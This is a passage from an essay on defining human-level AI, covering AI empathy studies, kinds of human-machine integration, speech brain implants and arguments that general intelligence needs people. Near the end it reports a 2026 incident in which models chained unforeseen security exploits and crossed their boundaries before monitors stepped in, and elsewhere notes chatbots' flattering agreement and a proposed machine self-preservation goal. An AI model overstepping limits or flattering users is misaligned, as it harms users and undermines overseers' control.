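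Involving a person doesn't necessarily make an AI's advice seem more empathic. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* describes an experiment in which people read medical advice with one of three labels: "human", "AI" or "human + AI". They rated advice labelled "AI" and "human + AI" as about equally empathic, and both as less empathic than advice labelled "human". The label didn't affect how easy they found the advice to understand.

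Only the label changes in these experiments, so the lower ratings can't be due to a lack of skill. They therefore wouldn't count against a machine under HLMI, which excludes advantages that come simply from being human. They might count under OpenAI's economic definition, because clients may pay less for the same words if they know a machine wrote them.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined a painful situation, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had just died. They then picked a card with a reply from one of two decks, accurately labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". In the first three studies, they chose the human deck 57 to 62 per cent of the time but rated the AI replies higher.

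The size of the AI's lead probably depended on who wrote the human replies. In the first two studies, ChatGPT-4o led undergraduate research assistants by more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. In the third, the human replies were carefully selected, some of them written by trained crisis responders, and the lead shrank to about 0.2 points. The third study also took its AI replies from earlier research, so the better human replies may not explain the whole change.

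One explanation for the preference for people is that human empathy involves a sacrifice that a chatbot does not make, such as giving up an hour to listen to a friend. But participants in the first two studies thought that the AI replies showed more effort than the human ones. If the sacrifice matters, it is probably because people care who is making the effort, not because they can detect it in the wording.

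### The counsellor and the friend

A counsellor could always find the right words for a client without feeling any emotion herself. She would notice when the client was avoiding a subject and know when to stay silent. A friend who shared the client's feelings could still respond badly. He might cry when she cried, but then talk for an hour about his own divorce and persuade her to phone her former husband at midnight.

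The counsellor has every part of socio-emotional competence except felt empathy, while the friend feels plenty of empathy but manages emotion badly, both his own and hers. Most people would say the counsellor is better at helping and the friend cares more. Under a definition of human-level AI based on performance, the counsellor has to qualify, because any standard that excluded her would also exclude some competent human counsellors.

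People can value support from a therapy chatbot even if they believe it has no feelings. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* reports that 212 users thanked the chatbot Wysa. One of them told it that it had no emotions, "yet you go out of your way to help others". Their gratitude doesn't show that they got better.

The first of two good objections to being satisfied with the counsellor is that feelings keep people honest and attentive, so a counsellor who felt nothing might stop trying when nobody was checking. That is a reasonable worry about a human, but a machine may or may not have some other reason to keep trying, and testers can look directly at whether it does.

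The other objection is that sympathetic words can be lies. If the counsellor says "my heart aches for you", she is deceiving her client. Wenger and colleagues note that some critics call AI empathy deceptive for this reason. But this applies only to claims about the speaker's own feelings. "That sounds exhausting, and you've had no help with it" shows understanding and is true whoever says it. An honest machine would have fewer phrases to choose from, and testers could check whether it still comforts people.

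Some people who work with AI care more about the counsellor's kind of competence. *Bridging the Socio-Emotional Gap* (Murali Rani, Berntsson Svensson and Feldt, 2025) reports interviews with ten software practitioners about AI as a teammate. They thought AI lacked social and emotional abilities, but they mainly complained about the practical results: it misunderstood what they wanted, lost track of the context, and couldn't share out the work before a deadline. They had little interest in a machine that acted emotional. One remarked that some human colleagues already fake their emotions, and AI just adds "an extra one with a fake emotion".

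Murali Rani and colleagues therefore describe the gap as functional and suggest "functional equivalents" for human traits. For example, an AI could report that it is 60 per cent confident where a self-aware colleague would admit to being unsure. It could also detect frustration in the wording of a message and explain things differently, as an empathetic colleague would.

Ten interviews are not much evidence. The three researchers drew the idea from six of them and used the other four to test whether it seemed relevant to practitioners, not whether it works. The practitioners may also have lowered their expectations to suit the AI they had. Software development is an unusually favourable case, because programmers mostly want code that runs. The researchers accept that what works there may not work in healthcare, where patients may want sympathy.

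### What a definition can require

A definition of human-level AI can include most parts of socio-emotional competence without requiring consciousness. Testers can check whether a machine recognises fear in a voice, works out what someone mistakenly believes, understands why someone is embarrassed, and calms people down. They can compare its performance with people's without considering what, if anything, it feels.

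Requiring a machine to manage its own emotions is slightly odd, because it may not have any. The practical purpose of this ability is to behave well under provocation, so a definition can require that behavior instead. For example, a nurse should stay courteous and give the right dose even after being insulted by a patient. A machine can meet or fail that standard whether or not it has emotions.

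Felt empathy is different because having it means feeling something. If a definition required it, nobody would know how to tell whether a machine qualified, since the counsellor example shows that the right words and actions don't prove there is a feeling behind them. Even if a machine did every nurse's and therapist's job better than they do, people would still argue about whether it was human-level. It makes more sense to treat felt empathy as a feature of human-like AI or as a separate moral question. Some writers believe that real empathy needs a living body. If they are right, machines without one lack felt empathy, but they could still have the other five parts unless those turn out to depend on it.

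Acting well in a relationship over time is the part most likely to depend on it. A definition can require this too, since people can observe whether a system keeps promises, remembers what matters to someone and disagrees when necessary. Current AI has a known weakness here. Psychologists interviewed by the Association for Psychological Science worry that chatbots agree with people too readily, and that this can reinforce bad decisions or even delusions.

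The models that Schlegel and colleagues tested could apparently tell when giving way was the wrong response. The test on managing other people's emotions has 20 questions, and each of five strategies, including giving way, compromising and standing firm, is the right answer to four of them. A model that always gave way would have scored 20 per cent, but the models averaged 75 per cent. So a model can correctly choose standing firm in a written test and still flatter the person it is talking to.

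Short experiments are unlikely to reveal this, because flattery is pleasant at first and harmful later. Most of the studies above used test questions or single replies. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* mentions a longer study, in which people benefited from a 25-minute conversation about their feelings whether they believed they were talking to a person or an AI.

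## Kinds of human-machine integration, from shared tasks to brain implants

If a machine lacks an ability that some definition of human-level AI requires, its developers can pair it with a person who has it. For example, a mathematician could pick the research questions for a program that can't tell which ones matter. The person and the machine then need an interface. The table lists five ways to combine them, roughly from the loosest to the tightest.

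| Kind | What passes between them | Who sets the goals | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A request and an answer | The person, each time | A nurse looks up a drug interaction |
| Person who checks or steers | Proposals one way, approvals and corrections the other | Usually the person | Software suggests doses and the nurse approves them |
| Team that learns from each other | Also lessons, in both directions | Usually the person | She corrects its warnings about falls, and it shows her early signs she had missed |
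| Standing partnership | A continuous exchange that affects what each attends to | The person, at least in theory | She thinks through every case with the same system for years |
| Brain-computer interface | Signals from the brain, or into it | The person | A paralysed nurse dictates notes by trying to speak |

*Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (Prakash and Mathewson, 2020) uses a similar scale. Coupling is how much the human and machine intelligence depend on each other, and which of the two is in charge is a separate question. LookOut, a Microsoft assistant that read incoming email and suggested calendar appointments, was loosely coupled, and the user was in charge because they made the final decision. Bolt is tightly coupled, with the machine in charge. It predicts which situations might come up next and asks online workers in advance what to do in each,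 so that it can act on their answers within milliseconds.

Coupling in this sense means how much of the thinking a person shares with a machine, not how physically close the two are. A novelist who spends a year arguing with a chatbot about every chapter, typing on an ordinary keyboard, shares much more of the thinking than someone who uses a brain implant only to dictate emails, in place of a keyboard. Implants come last in the table because the connection is so direct, but they don't necessarily involve more shared thinking than the other kinds.

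Prakash and Mathewson call a system hybrid if it uses both human and machine intelligence at any stage, including when people label its training data. They conclude that all existing AI systems are hybrid. Their definition is a useful reminder of how much human work goes into AI, but it would make the claim that general intelligence requires people and machines together almost trivially true. The claim is interesting only if the person takes part while the system is running.

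### From tool to partner

A person who uses a tool decides what she wants, gets it and puts the tool away. Checking or steering a machine takes more sustained attention. Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019) distinguish two versions in *Hybrid Intelligence*. In one, the machine supports a human decision. For example, software predicts cancer from a scan and a doctor decides whether to accept the prediction. In the other, people help the machine, for example by labelling images that it can't yet classify. Unlike the doctor, who pursues her own goals, workers who label images usually pursue someone else's.

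Hybrid intelligence, as Dellermann and colleagues define it, also requires that the person and the machine achieve complex goals together, get better results than either could alone, and keep improving by learning from each other. Their example is AlphaGo, which learned from expert Go players' games and then played moves that experts had never imagined, which led professionals to try new styles. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger still without studying any human games.

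Prakash and Mathewson object that mutual learning is too strict a condition, since a person who trains a simple image classifier may learn nothing from it. The requirement for better results is also odd, because it can exclude a pair that once qualified even if they work together exactly as before. A nurse and a program that together catch more drug errors than either alone would count as hybrid intelligence, but they would stop counting if the next version of the program caught every error without her.

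Dellermann and colleagues thought hybrid intelligence was the most likely division of labour between people and machines for decades to come. They believed AGI was a long way off, and that people's flexibility, creativity and empathy would complement machines' skill with large amounts of data. The mathematical results of 2026 make this division look dated, at least for creativity.

The idea of a standing partnership is much older. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it means two different organisms living closely together. At the time, people had to give a computer a fully formulated problem and then wait. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way, formulating his problem today, spending tomorrow with a programmer, and waiting until next week for the computer to calculate the answer in 47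 seconds.

Licklider wanted computers to help people while they were still working out what the problem was, and to do so fast enough to be useful in situations such as battle. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines did the routine work. But he conceded that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future, and saw human-computer symbiosis as a stage before that.

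Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, wanted to improve the whole combination of person and equipment. His 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* describes a trained person using language, tools and methods, and argues that changing any of these can change which problems the person can solve. Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick, showed how much it slowed down writing, and asked how civilisation would have developed if every pencil had been that clumsy. The demonstration suggests that a very slow interface holds thinking back, but it doesn't show that speeding up a fast one helps nearly as much.

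Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, describe a closer partnership they call symbiotic cognition. People remain responsible for goals and value judgements, AI recognises patterns and processes information quickly, and each constrains the other. This resembles Licklider's plan, but Gutoreva and colleagues think AI is becoming part of the user's self, because it influences what people notice before they consciously deliberate. If software puts one patient's chart at the top of the screen, it has already affected what the nurse will try to do first, so it is less clear than it was in 1960 that the person sets the goals.

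Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring this coupling by how much a person's decisions and the AI's reveal about each other over time. This measure would be misleading on its own, because a nurse who copied every suggestion could score very high while contributing nothing. Their alternative, measuring how far people's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions, would expose the copying. They propose symbiotic cognition as a way to make AI safer and don't claim that general intelligence depends on it.

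### How an implant turns brain signals into words

The best speech implants record from the part of the brain that controls the muscles used in speaking, so the user has to try to speak. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes one in detail. Its user has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) identifies him as Casey Harrell. He can still think clearly, but few people can understand his speech.

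Surgeons placed four small grids of 64 electrodes each in Harrell's brain. The electrodes pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons. Every 20 milliseconds, the system calculates how often the voltage at each electrode crossed a threshold, which indicates how often neurons fired, and how strong the signal was. This gives two numbers per electrode, or 512 in total.

Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses these numbers to estimate the probability of silence and of each of the 39 speech sounds of American English. Language models then find the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. A synthetic voice based on recordings from before Harrell's illness can read the sentence aloud.

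The language models can fix many mistakes. For example, if the network can't distinguish whether Harrell tried to say a P or a B, they will choose "pain" over "bane" after "I'm in a lot of". But they could also replace an unusual word he meant with a common one. Harrell can correct the text on the screen by moving a cursor with his brain signals or his eyes, which keeps him in control of what he says.

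Control will be harder to maintain if implants can read silent thoughts. The company Paradromics has found that its first participant's brain activity differs between speech she attempts and speech she only imagines. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, points out that a system must distinguish what someone wants to say from words she is reading, imagining or deliberately suppressing. A nurse might think "this man is impossible" while intending to say "I'll be right with you." She would need some way to approve the second sentence and keep the first to herself, and this would take time.

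### Patients, speed and errors

Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts* reports that the first implant to decode words for a person who couldn't speak came in 2021 and had a vocabulary of 50 words. Teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) did much better in 2023, but their systems got about a quarter of the words wrong. Card and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Davis, have since almost eliminated errors in tests where Harrell repeats sentences from a screen.

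| System | User | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | One person with ALS | 62 | 23.8% |
| UCSF, 2023 | One woman after a stroke | 78 | About 25% |
| UC Davis, Harrell using his voice | One man with ALS | 31 | Under 1% |
| UC Davis, Harrell mouthing silently | The same man | 50 | 3.5% |
| Neuralink, October 2026 | One person with ALS | 75 | 5.8% |

IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that the result from Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, comes from one participant's first week of use in a trial called VOICE, which should eventually include about six people. The trial mainly measures safety over the first year, and speech performance is secondary. Neuralink hasn't said whether 75 words a minute was an average or a peak, or whether the participant was repeating set sentences. 江流川 (2026) argues in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that these details matter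 and that Harrell's long record of home use may be the more important achievement.

Everyday use is harder. Harrell used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. He rated 53 per cent of them as completely correct, corrected another 13 per cent and rated 26 per cent as mostly correct.

The system is better than these numbers suggest, because Harrell often ran several sentences together and a single wrong plural counted as an error. If a system gets 97 per cent of words right and the errors are independent, only 54 per cent of its 20-word sentences will be perfect (0.97 to the power of 20). Harrell found the implant good enough for him to keep a full-time job.

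His system needs wires through the skin, a cart full of computers and about 20 minutes of setup by a carer each day. Paradromics' implant sends its data wirelessly. The company's first participant, a woman in her sixties, received it in June 2026, and by September she was answering open questions and talking to her grandchildren on the phone. The company quotes three sentences that the system decoded perfectly. That is encouraging, but three sentences are far too few to estimate an error rate.

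Other companies want to avoid opening the skull or putting anything into brain tissue. Synchron threads its electrodes through a vein to lie beside the part of the brain that controls movement. The surgery is gentler, but the signals are less detailed, so users mostly click and select items on a screen. Synchron reported in 2024 that none of the six patients in its American trial had died or become more disabled because of the device within a year. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, hopes to use molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. It was at the research stage when it launched in January 2026.

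### From words per minute to bits per second

To compare an implant with other kinds of human activity, Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, convert words into bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister count five characters per word and about one bit per character. A character carries so little information because English is predictable. After a "q", for example, a "u" tells the reader almost nothing. At $W$ words per minute, the rate $R$ in bits per second is therefore:

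$$R = \frac{W}{60} \times 5 \times 1 = \frac{W}{12}$$

At 5 bits per word, the Neuralink participant's 75 words a minute equal about 6.3 bits per second, or about 5.9 if only correct words are counted.

| Channel | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Harrell typing with a head-controlled mouse | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Harrell's implant, everyday use | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink participant | 75 | 6.3 |
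| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Clear narration | 160 | 13 |

The number of bits per character is uncertain. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a range of 1.0 to 1.5, and the top of that range would raise the Neuralink figure to 9.4 and the narrator's to 20. Whichever value is used, the Neuralink participant is a little less than half as fast as the narrator.

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour in general conveys information at about 10 bits per second. In one of their examples, a champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded first looks at the cube for about 5.5 seconds and memorises which of roughly 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements it is in. That is 65 bits, or about 12 bits per second. The senses take in about a billion bits per second, but the brain discards nearly all of it.

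"About 10" bits per second is a loose estimate. Zheng and Meister's list of measurements includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech in 17 languages. The speech figure is much higher than the narrator's 13 partly because it is based on predicting each syllable only from the one before, while the figure of one bit per character allows for much more context. A range of 5 to 50 would cover nearly everything on the list, and the speech implants are near the bottom of that range.

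Results for pointing are similar. With small targets, Harrell can move a cursor at 2.9 bits per second using his implant, but only 0.8 using an eye tracker, which is a camera next to the screen. With larger targets the eye tracker was faster, at 2.6 to the implant's 1.7. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people reached about 5 to 6 bits per second with an ordinary mouse and less than 0.5 with a device worn on the head, although their tasks were different from Harrell's.

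How much an implant helps depends on what the user could do before. Harrell was about nine times faster with his implant than with his head-controlled mouse, but an advanced typist who switched to Neuralink's system would become slower.

### Should people merge with machines?

Musk wants to do more than help patients. He argues that people have a "bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow to express what the brain can think, and that a faster interface would let people be "symbiotic with AI". He fears that people will fall behind AI without one.

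Zheng and Meister reject the assumption that people think faster than they can type, which they call the Musk illusion. A person could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, so she feels as if she could do them all, but she does them one at a time. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes he had, and that a telephone would be enough.

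This seems right as a forecast for the next few years, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Jiang points out that the measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. The Rubik's cube example is some evidence against such a stream, because memorising the cube is slow even though it takes little movement. No implant has yet been faster than ordinary speech, so nobody has tested the limit directly.

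Matt Angle runs Paradromics, which gives him a commercial reason to side with Musk. But in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he largely accepts the slow figures for human thought and thinks they undermine the idea of implants as a form of transcendence. He still wants implants that record a great deal of data, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, even though the number itself takes only a few bits to send. He adds that people want to see their children's faces and move their own limbs, and would not be satisfied with a spoken description or a robot that takes orders. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they do little to support Musk's argument.

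In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s tiny robots will connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud. He thinks the growth of our ancestors' neocortex made language, art and science possible, and that adding artificial neocortex would make people capable of kinds of thought that nobody can have now. He predicts that this will have multiplied human intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

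A limit of 10 bits per second is less of a problem for this plan than for Musk's, because most of the extra thinking would happen inside the enlarged system and only the conclusions would have to come out. But a person with a chatbot can already do something similar. She types a short question, the computer does an enormous amount of work, and she reads a short answer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes much the same point in *Superintelligence* (2014). He doubts that implants will be an important route to greater intelligence, because healthy people can get most of the benefits from computers outside the body without risking infection or bleeding in the brain. The eye already sends nearly 10 million bits per second to the brain, which is very good at interpreting them. More data wouldn't help unless the rest of the brain could also make sense of it faster.

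Bostrom also doubts that people could download ideas directly. Computers can exchange files because they use common formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing things, so an implant would have to translate between them. Jiang makes a similar objection to uploading physical skills. Copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else would work only if it also suited the other person's hands, muscles and senses.

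Harrell's implant can translate his brain activity into words because English speakers share a small set of sounds, he already knew how to produce them, and the decoder learned from many examples of his brain activity paired with known sentences. No such labelled examples exist for an experienced nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse.

Kurzweil could reply that the brain would do the translating itself. A baby's brain learns to use its eyes without anyone supplying a format, and an adult's might learn to use an artificial neocortex after years of practice. Bostrom considers this possibility but suspects that the adult brain isn't adaptable enough and that most of the gains would still be available without surgery. Today's speech implants can't show whether an adult brain could learn this, because they only read from the brain.

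## The argument that general intelligence needs people in the system

General intelligence requires an interface between people and machines only if people contribute something that machines can't get any other way. No single author seems to have made the whole case for this, but it follows from four claims that different authors make or come close to making:

1. Human-level intelligence includes creative and socio-emotional competence.
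2. These competences depend on something that computation alone doesn't supply.
3. Coupling a machine with people supplies it.
4. Nothing else does.

If all four are true, only a system that includes people can reach human level. But "competence" has to mean the same thing in every step. If step 1 is about skill, such as calming a frightened patient, step 2 has to be about skill too. Showing that computers have no feelings isn't enough, unless a machine without feelings would be worse at calming people.

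Signorelli (2017) supports a strong version of step 1 in *Can Computers overcome Humans?*, arguing that a computer can't surpass human abilities unless it can also dance, create and feel as well as people do. HLMI covers dancing and creating, but a definition based on performance can't require feeling.

Step 2 is more controversial, and there are at least four candidates for the missing ingredient.

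### A living body

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argues that people need feelings to make good decisions. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he describes a patient he calls Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a brain tumour and the surgery to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests but felt very little. He could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort some documents, and he lost his job and then his savings. He could list many sensible responses to a social problem in the laboratory, but he said afterwards that he still wouldn't know what to do.

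Damasio's explanation is that experience attaches bodily feelings to options, so a bad option feels bad before a person has reasoned about it. He and his colleagues tested this with a card game. Two decks paid 100 dollars a card, but their penalties were so large that players lost an average of 250 dollars for every ten cards. The other two paid only 50 dollars a card, but players gained an average of 250 dollars for every ten. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, apparently before they knew what was wrong with it. Patients with damage like Elliot's didn't, and they kept choosing the bad decks.

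Tiago Maia and James McClelland later questioned players more closely and found that those who chose well could usually already say which decks were better. So the feelings may not have come before the knowledge. Even if Damasio is right about people, a short program that kept a running average for each deck would learn to avoid the bad ones without any bodily response.

Damasio could reply that a game with four decks is not like real life. Elliot gave good answers in the laboratory but failed outside it, and a machine that does well on written tests of emotional intelligence might also fail in practice. That is a good reason to watch how machines behave over months. Options have to be ranked somehow, but Elliot's case doesn't show that only feelings can rank them. A machine could use a learned estimate of how each option will turn out.

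Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, raise a different problem. AI researchers often describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without saying whose goals they are. Living things have their own goal of staying alive, which they pursue through homeostasis, the process of keeping conditions such as body temperature within narrow limits. Man and Damasio think that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should also have the goal of preserving itself.

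Markose, Prescott and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow and general intelligence*, report that many of the editors of a collection of papers on general intelligence trace the breadth of human intelligence to the need to keep a body alive. The editors may be right about where human intelligence came from, but machines could still reach the same abilities in another way. It isn't clear, for example, that a machine nurse would need to care about its own survival. A hospital wants a nurse who cares whether the patient survives, and a strong concern for her own survival might make her avoid infectious patients.

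### Membership of a community

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that AI lacks a social component of intelligence. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) describes intelligence as a property of societies and says that most of what a brain does is extract knowledge from the groups around it. A baby's family uses the same name for the same object every time, and Collins speculates that this is how children first learn the difference between true and false. Language models skip this stage and start with the internet, where people contradict each other. Their developers try to correct the results only after this training.

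This argument doesn't depend on consciousness. Collins imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and who learns about the world only from the internet. He thinks the child would be conscious but would never form a stable picture of the world.

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) describe how Collins sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. A physics professor had written it and it looked professional, but the physicists recognised it as fringe science and ignored it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the style seemed wrong, and they considered attacks on relativity out of date. Collins and Thorne argue that experts learn to make such judgements mainly by talking to each other in closed groups, and that language models cannot access this talk, or at least currently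 do not.

A machine could easily find some of these clues, such as the author's record and who cites the journal. Conversation is harder to access, but a hospital could let a machine listen to nurses when they change shifts, and a laboratory could do something similar.

Collins's own career suggests that conversation might be enough to become fluent in a field. He is a sociologist, not a physicist, but he has studied gravitational-wave researchers for 45 years and twice did well in tests where he had to pass for one. He calls this fluency interactional expertise because people can acquire it by talking with practitioners, without doing the work themselves. Perhaps a machine that talked with practitioners could acquire it too.

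Collins and Thorne might answer that machines only appear to acquire such understanding. They discuss a variant of the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle, that ChatGPT got wrong in 2023 and later models got right. They attribute the improvement to people having written about the variant or corrected the models by hand, not to better reasoning. They then invented a new variant, on which people and models gave starkly different answers, and predicted that models would soon catch up in the same way.

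This explanation is hard to test because it fits both failure and later success. A better test would use problems that nobody has discussed in writing. ARC-AGI-3 comes close, and the best models now do very well on it, but it tests little social understanding.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, also argue that human intelligence is collective and that comparing AI with individuals is a category error. But if intelligence belongs only to the collective, no single person has it either. A "human-level" machine is normally judged against a person, and that person also relies on a language and methods that other people developed. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger say that AI systems work in isolation and do not cooperate. This is no longer a safe generalisation, since researchers have seen groups of interacting models develop shared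 conventions.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) mentions that research but denies that such conventions are real norms. He treats membership of a community as a matter of standing rather than skill, and borrows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of a language game, a shared practice with rules for what counts as a correct move. When a nurse tells a colleague that a patient has had his antibiotics, she commits herself to the truth of that claim, and her colleagues can hold her responsible if it is false. A language model can produce the same sentence, but people decide whether it is correct and answer for the consequences, and it counts for something only if they take it up.

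Fenoglio thinks this will remain true however capable the models become. He compares the person to the pilot of an increasingly sophisticated aircraft and writes, "The human is constitutive of what the system is". Without a person, the system would be of a fundamentally different kind, with nobody to make judgements or take responsibility.

This comes closest of the candidates to saying that people must be part of the system. Fenoglio also wants discussion of AGI to turn to "new forms of human–machine integration". But he doesn't claim that integration would produce general intelligence. He thinks the usual idea of AGI is a category mistake.

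But two things can differ in nature and still do the same job, as Fenoglio himself points out with the example of aeroplanes, which fly without copying birds. "Human-level" refers only to how well the job is done. If a machine nurse gives the wrong dose, it matters a great deal who is responsible, but the answer doesn't change how often the dose is wrong. Fenoglio also says that no behaviour could ever show that a machine has the standing he describes. His version of step 2 may therefore be true, but it isn't about skill.

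### People who decide what is valuable

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi argued that creativity lies partly outside the creator. His book *Creativity* (1996) describes a system with three parts. In painting, these are a domain of existing styles and techniques, a person who changes something in it, and a field of critics, curators, teachers and collectors who decide whether the change is worth keeping. He gave the field so much weight that he was willing to say Raphael was creative in the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, when his reputation was high, but not in between.

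Most people would rather say the critics in between were wrong. Csikszentmihalyi replies that this just means trusting today's critics over earlier ones, and that future critics may disagree with both. His reply is a fair point about how people come to call things creative, but it seems less convincing as an account of Raphael's ability, which can't have changed after his death.

Even Csikszentmihalyi's view doesn't require the critics to be part of the painter. Raphael needed patrons and admirers, but they weren't part of his ability to paint. A machine can submit its work to critics too, as it does when mathematicians judge its proofs. So a painter or a machine needs people only as an audience, which is much less than step 3 claims.

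A stronger version of the argument starts from Csikszentmihalyi's view that creative people learn their field's standards and use them to discard their own bad ideas. A machine that couldn't learn those standards would need a person to choose among its ideas. But whether a machine can learn them is a question about skill, and nothing in his account suggests that a machine must lack that skill.

### Problems with no fixed answer

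Zheng Nanning and colleagues (2017) argue in *Hybrid-augmented intelligence* that machines can't completely replace people, "no matter how intelligent machines are", because human life is uncertain and its problems are open-ended. A nurse faces such a problem when a patient says he wants no more treatment, then asks when his next scan is. She can't look up in a manual what he means or what would count as dealing with it well.

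People also struggle with uncertainty, so this argument works only if there is a reason why people can cope with it and machines never could. Will Conner, who stresses that he is no expert, suggests one in the discussion at Daily Nous. He proposes that general intelligence requires the ability to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. If that is right, he says, language models can't be generally intelligent even in principle, because they lack agency and autonomy.

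Machines can already be flexible in how they pursue a goal. Fenoglio cites an incident from July 2026 in which models trying to do well on a narrow test linked together several security exploits that nobody had foreseen, and crossed their intended boundaries before human monitors stepped in. He emphasises that people still set the goal. That is true, but it gives little reason to think that no machine could form a sensible new goal. The incident gives more reason to be careful about letting machines try to form their own goals.

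A human nurse doesn't choose all the goals either. She may help the patient work out what he wants, but he decides whether to continue treatment. The decision is his because it is his life, and it would still be his even if the nurse were a machine far better than any human at understanding him.

Zheng Nanning and colleagues also offer two remedies. Developers can bring human cognitive abilities into an AI system or give it "human-like cognitive models". The first remedy keeps a person involved, but the second doesn't need one in the finished system, because a cognitive model is a program that imitates some aspect of human thought. So Zheng and colleagues don't hold step 4, despite their strong words about replacing people.

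### The alien on the radio and the brain in a vat

Chen and colleagues use two thought experiments to argue that intelligence doesn't require a body. People would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to them by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. Chen and colleagues add that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

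Conner objects that Hawking did have a body, and that the other two examples may show intelligence without showing *general* intelligence. He also thinks that Chen and colleagues have misunderstood the requirement for a body. On his reading, an intelligent system must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, which doesn't require arms and legs. But a radio conversation provides some feedback, so the alien may meet this requirement.

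Tim Maudlin's comments in the same discussion help explain why the alien seems so convincing. He would more readily infer intelligence from the behaviour of an alien, even one made of silicon, than from that of a machine built by a large team of engineers, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as people did. So when people imagine the alien, they may be imagining a past in which it had a body and a community, even if all they hear is a voice.

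The case of the brain in the vat is even less clear. Damasio discusses a similar case in *Descartes' Error* and argues that the brain wouldn't have a normal mind without the signals it usually gets from the body. If the vat supplied those signals, it would act as a substitute body. Collins could also ask where the brain came from, because a retired nurse's brain would come from someone who had a family, schooling and a career, while a brain grown in the vat would be more like his newborn with nothing but the internet.

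Neither example refutes Damasio or Collins, but the alien is a serious problem for the conclusion of the four-step argument. If general intelligence requires a living body, an upbringing, critics and open-ended problems, an alien could have all of these without ever meeting a human. At most, the argument could show that the machines we build need people.

Someone could reply that the alien isn't *human-level*, because it can't do what people do. It might be a brilliant engineer but have no idea why mourners sometimes laugh at a funeral. To learn this, it would have to talk to people, or perhaps just listen to them for long enough, but it wouldn't have to be joined to one.

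### Would an artificial body do?

Step 4 holds only if coupling has no alternative, yet several of the authors who best support step 2 suggest alternatives. Man and Damasio, for example, want to build machines that can sense threats to their own existence, and they don't suggest connecting these machines to a person who already has feelings. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they expect such a robot to develop an "artificial equivalent of feeling" to guide it away from danger.

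Markose and colleagues describe an early step in this direction. Researchers gave an artificial agent in a virtual environment internal needs, including heat and hydration. They tested it in three situations, one of which required it to adapt how it navigated. Stressful surroundings made the needs harder to meet, but the agent still kept them in balance.

Nothing in the simulation felt cold or thirsty, and a physical robot with a draining battery might not feel anything either. If step 2 is about felt emotion, nobody knows how to tell whether an artificial body would produce it. If step 2 is about what feelings do, such as steering an agent away from bad options, the simulation is modest evidence that a machine can have a substitute for them.

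Collins argues instead that to acquire a human-like moral sense, a machine would have to be "brought up" in an ordinary family, much as researchers raised the chimpanzees Washoe and Nim Chimpsky among people to teach them language. The chimpanzees made little progress, but Collins thinks computers are more promising, though they would have to understand speech and recognise objects about as well as a physically disabled child. He isn't sure it would work, but he doesn't rule it out. In a presentation on his research, he likewise said that computers won't be able to mimic human performance "until they can be embedded in social life".

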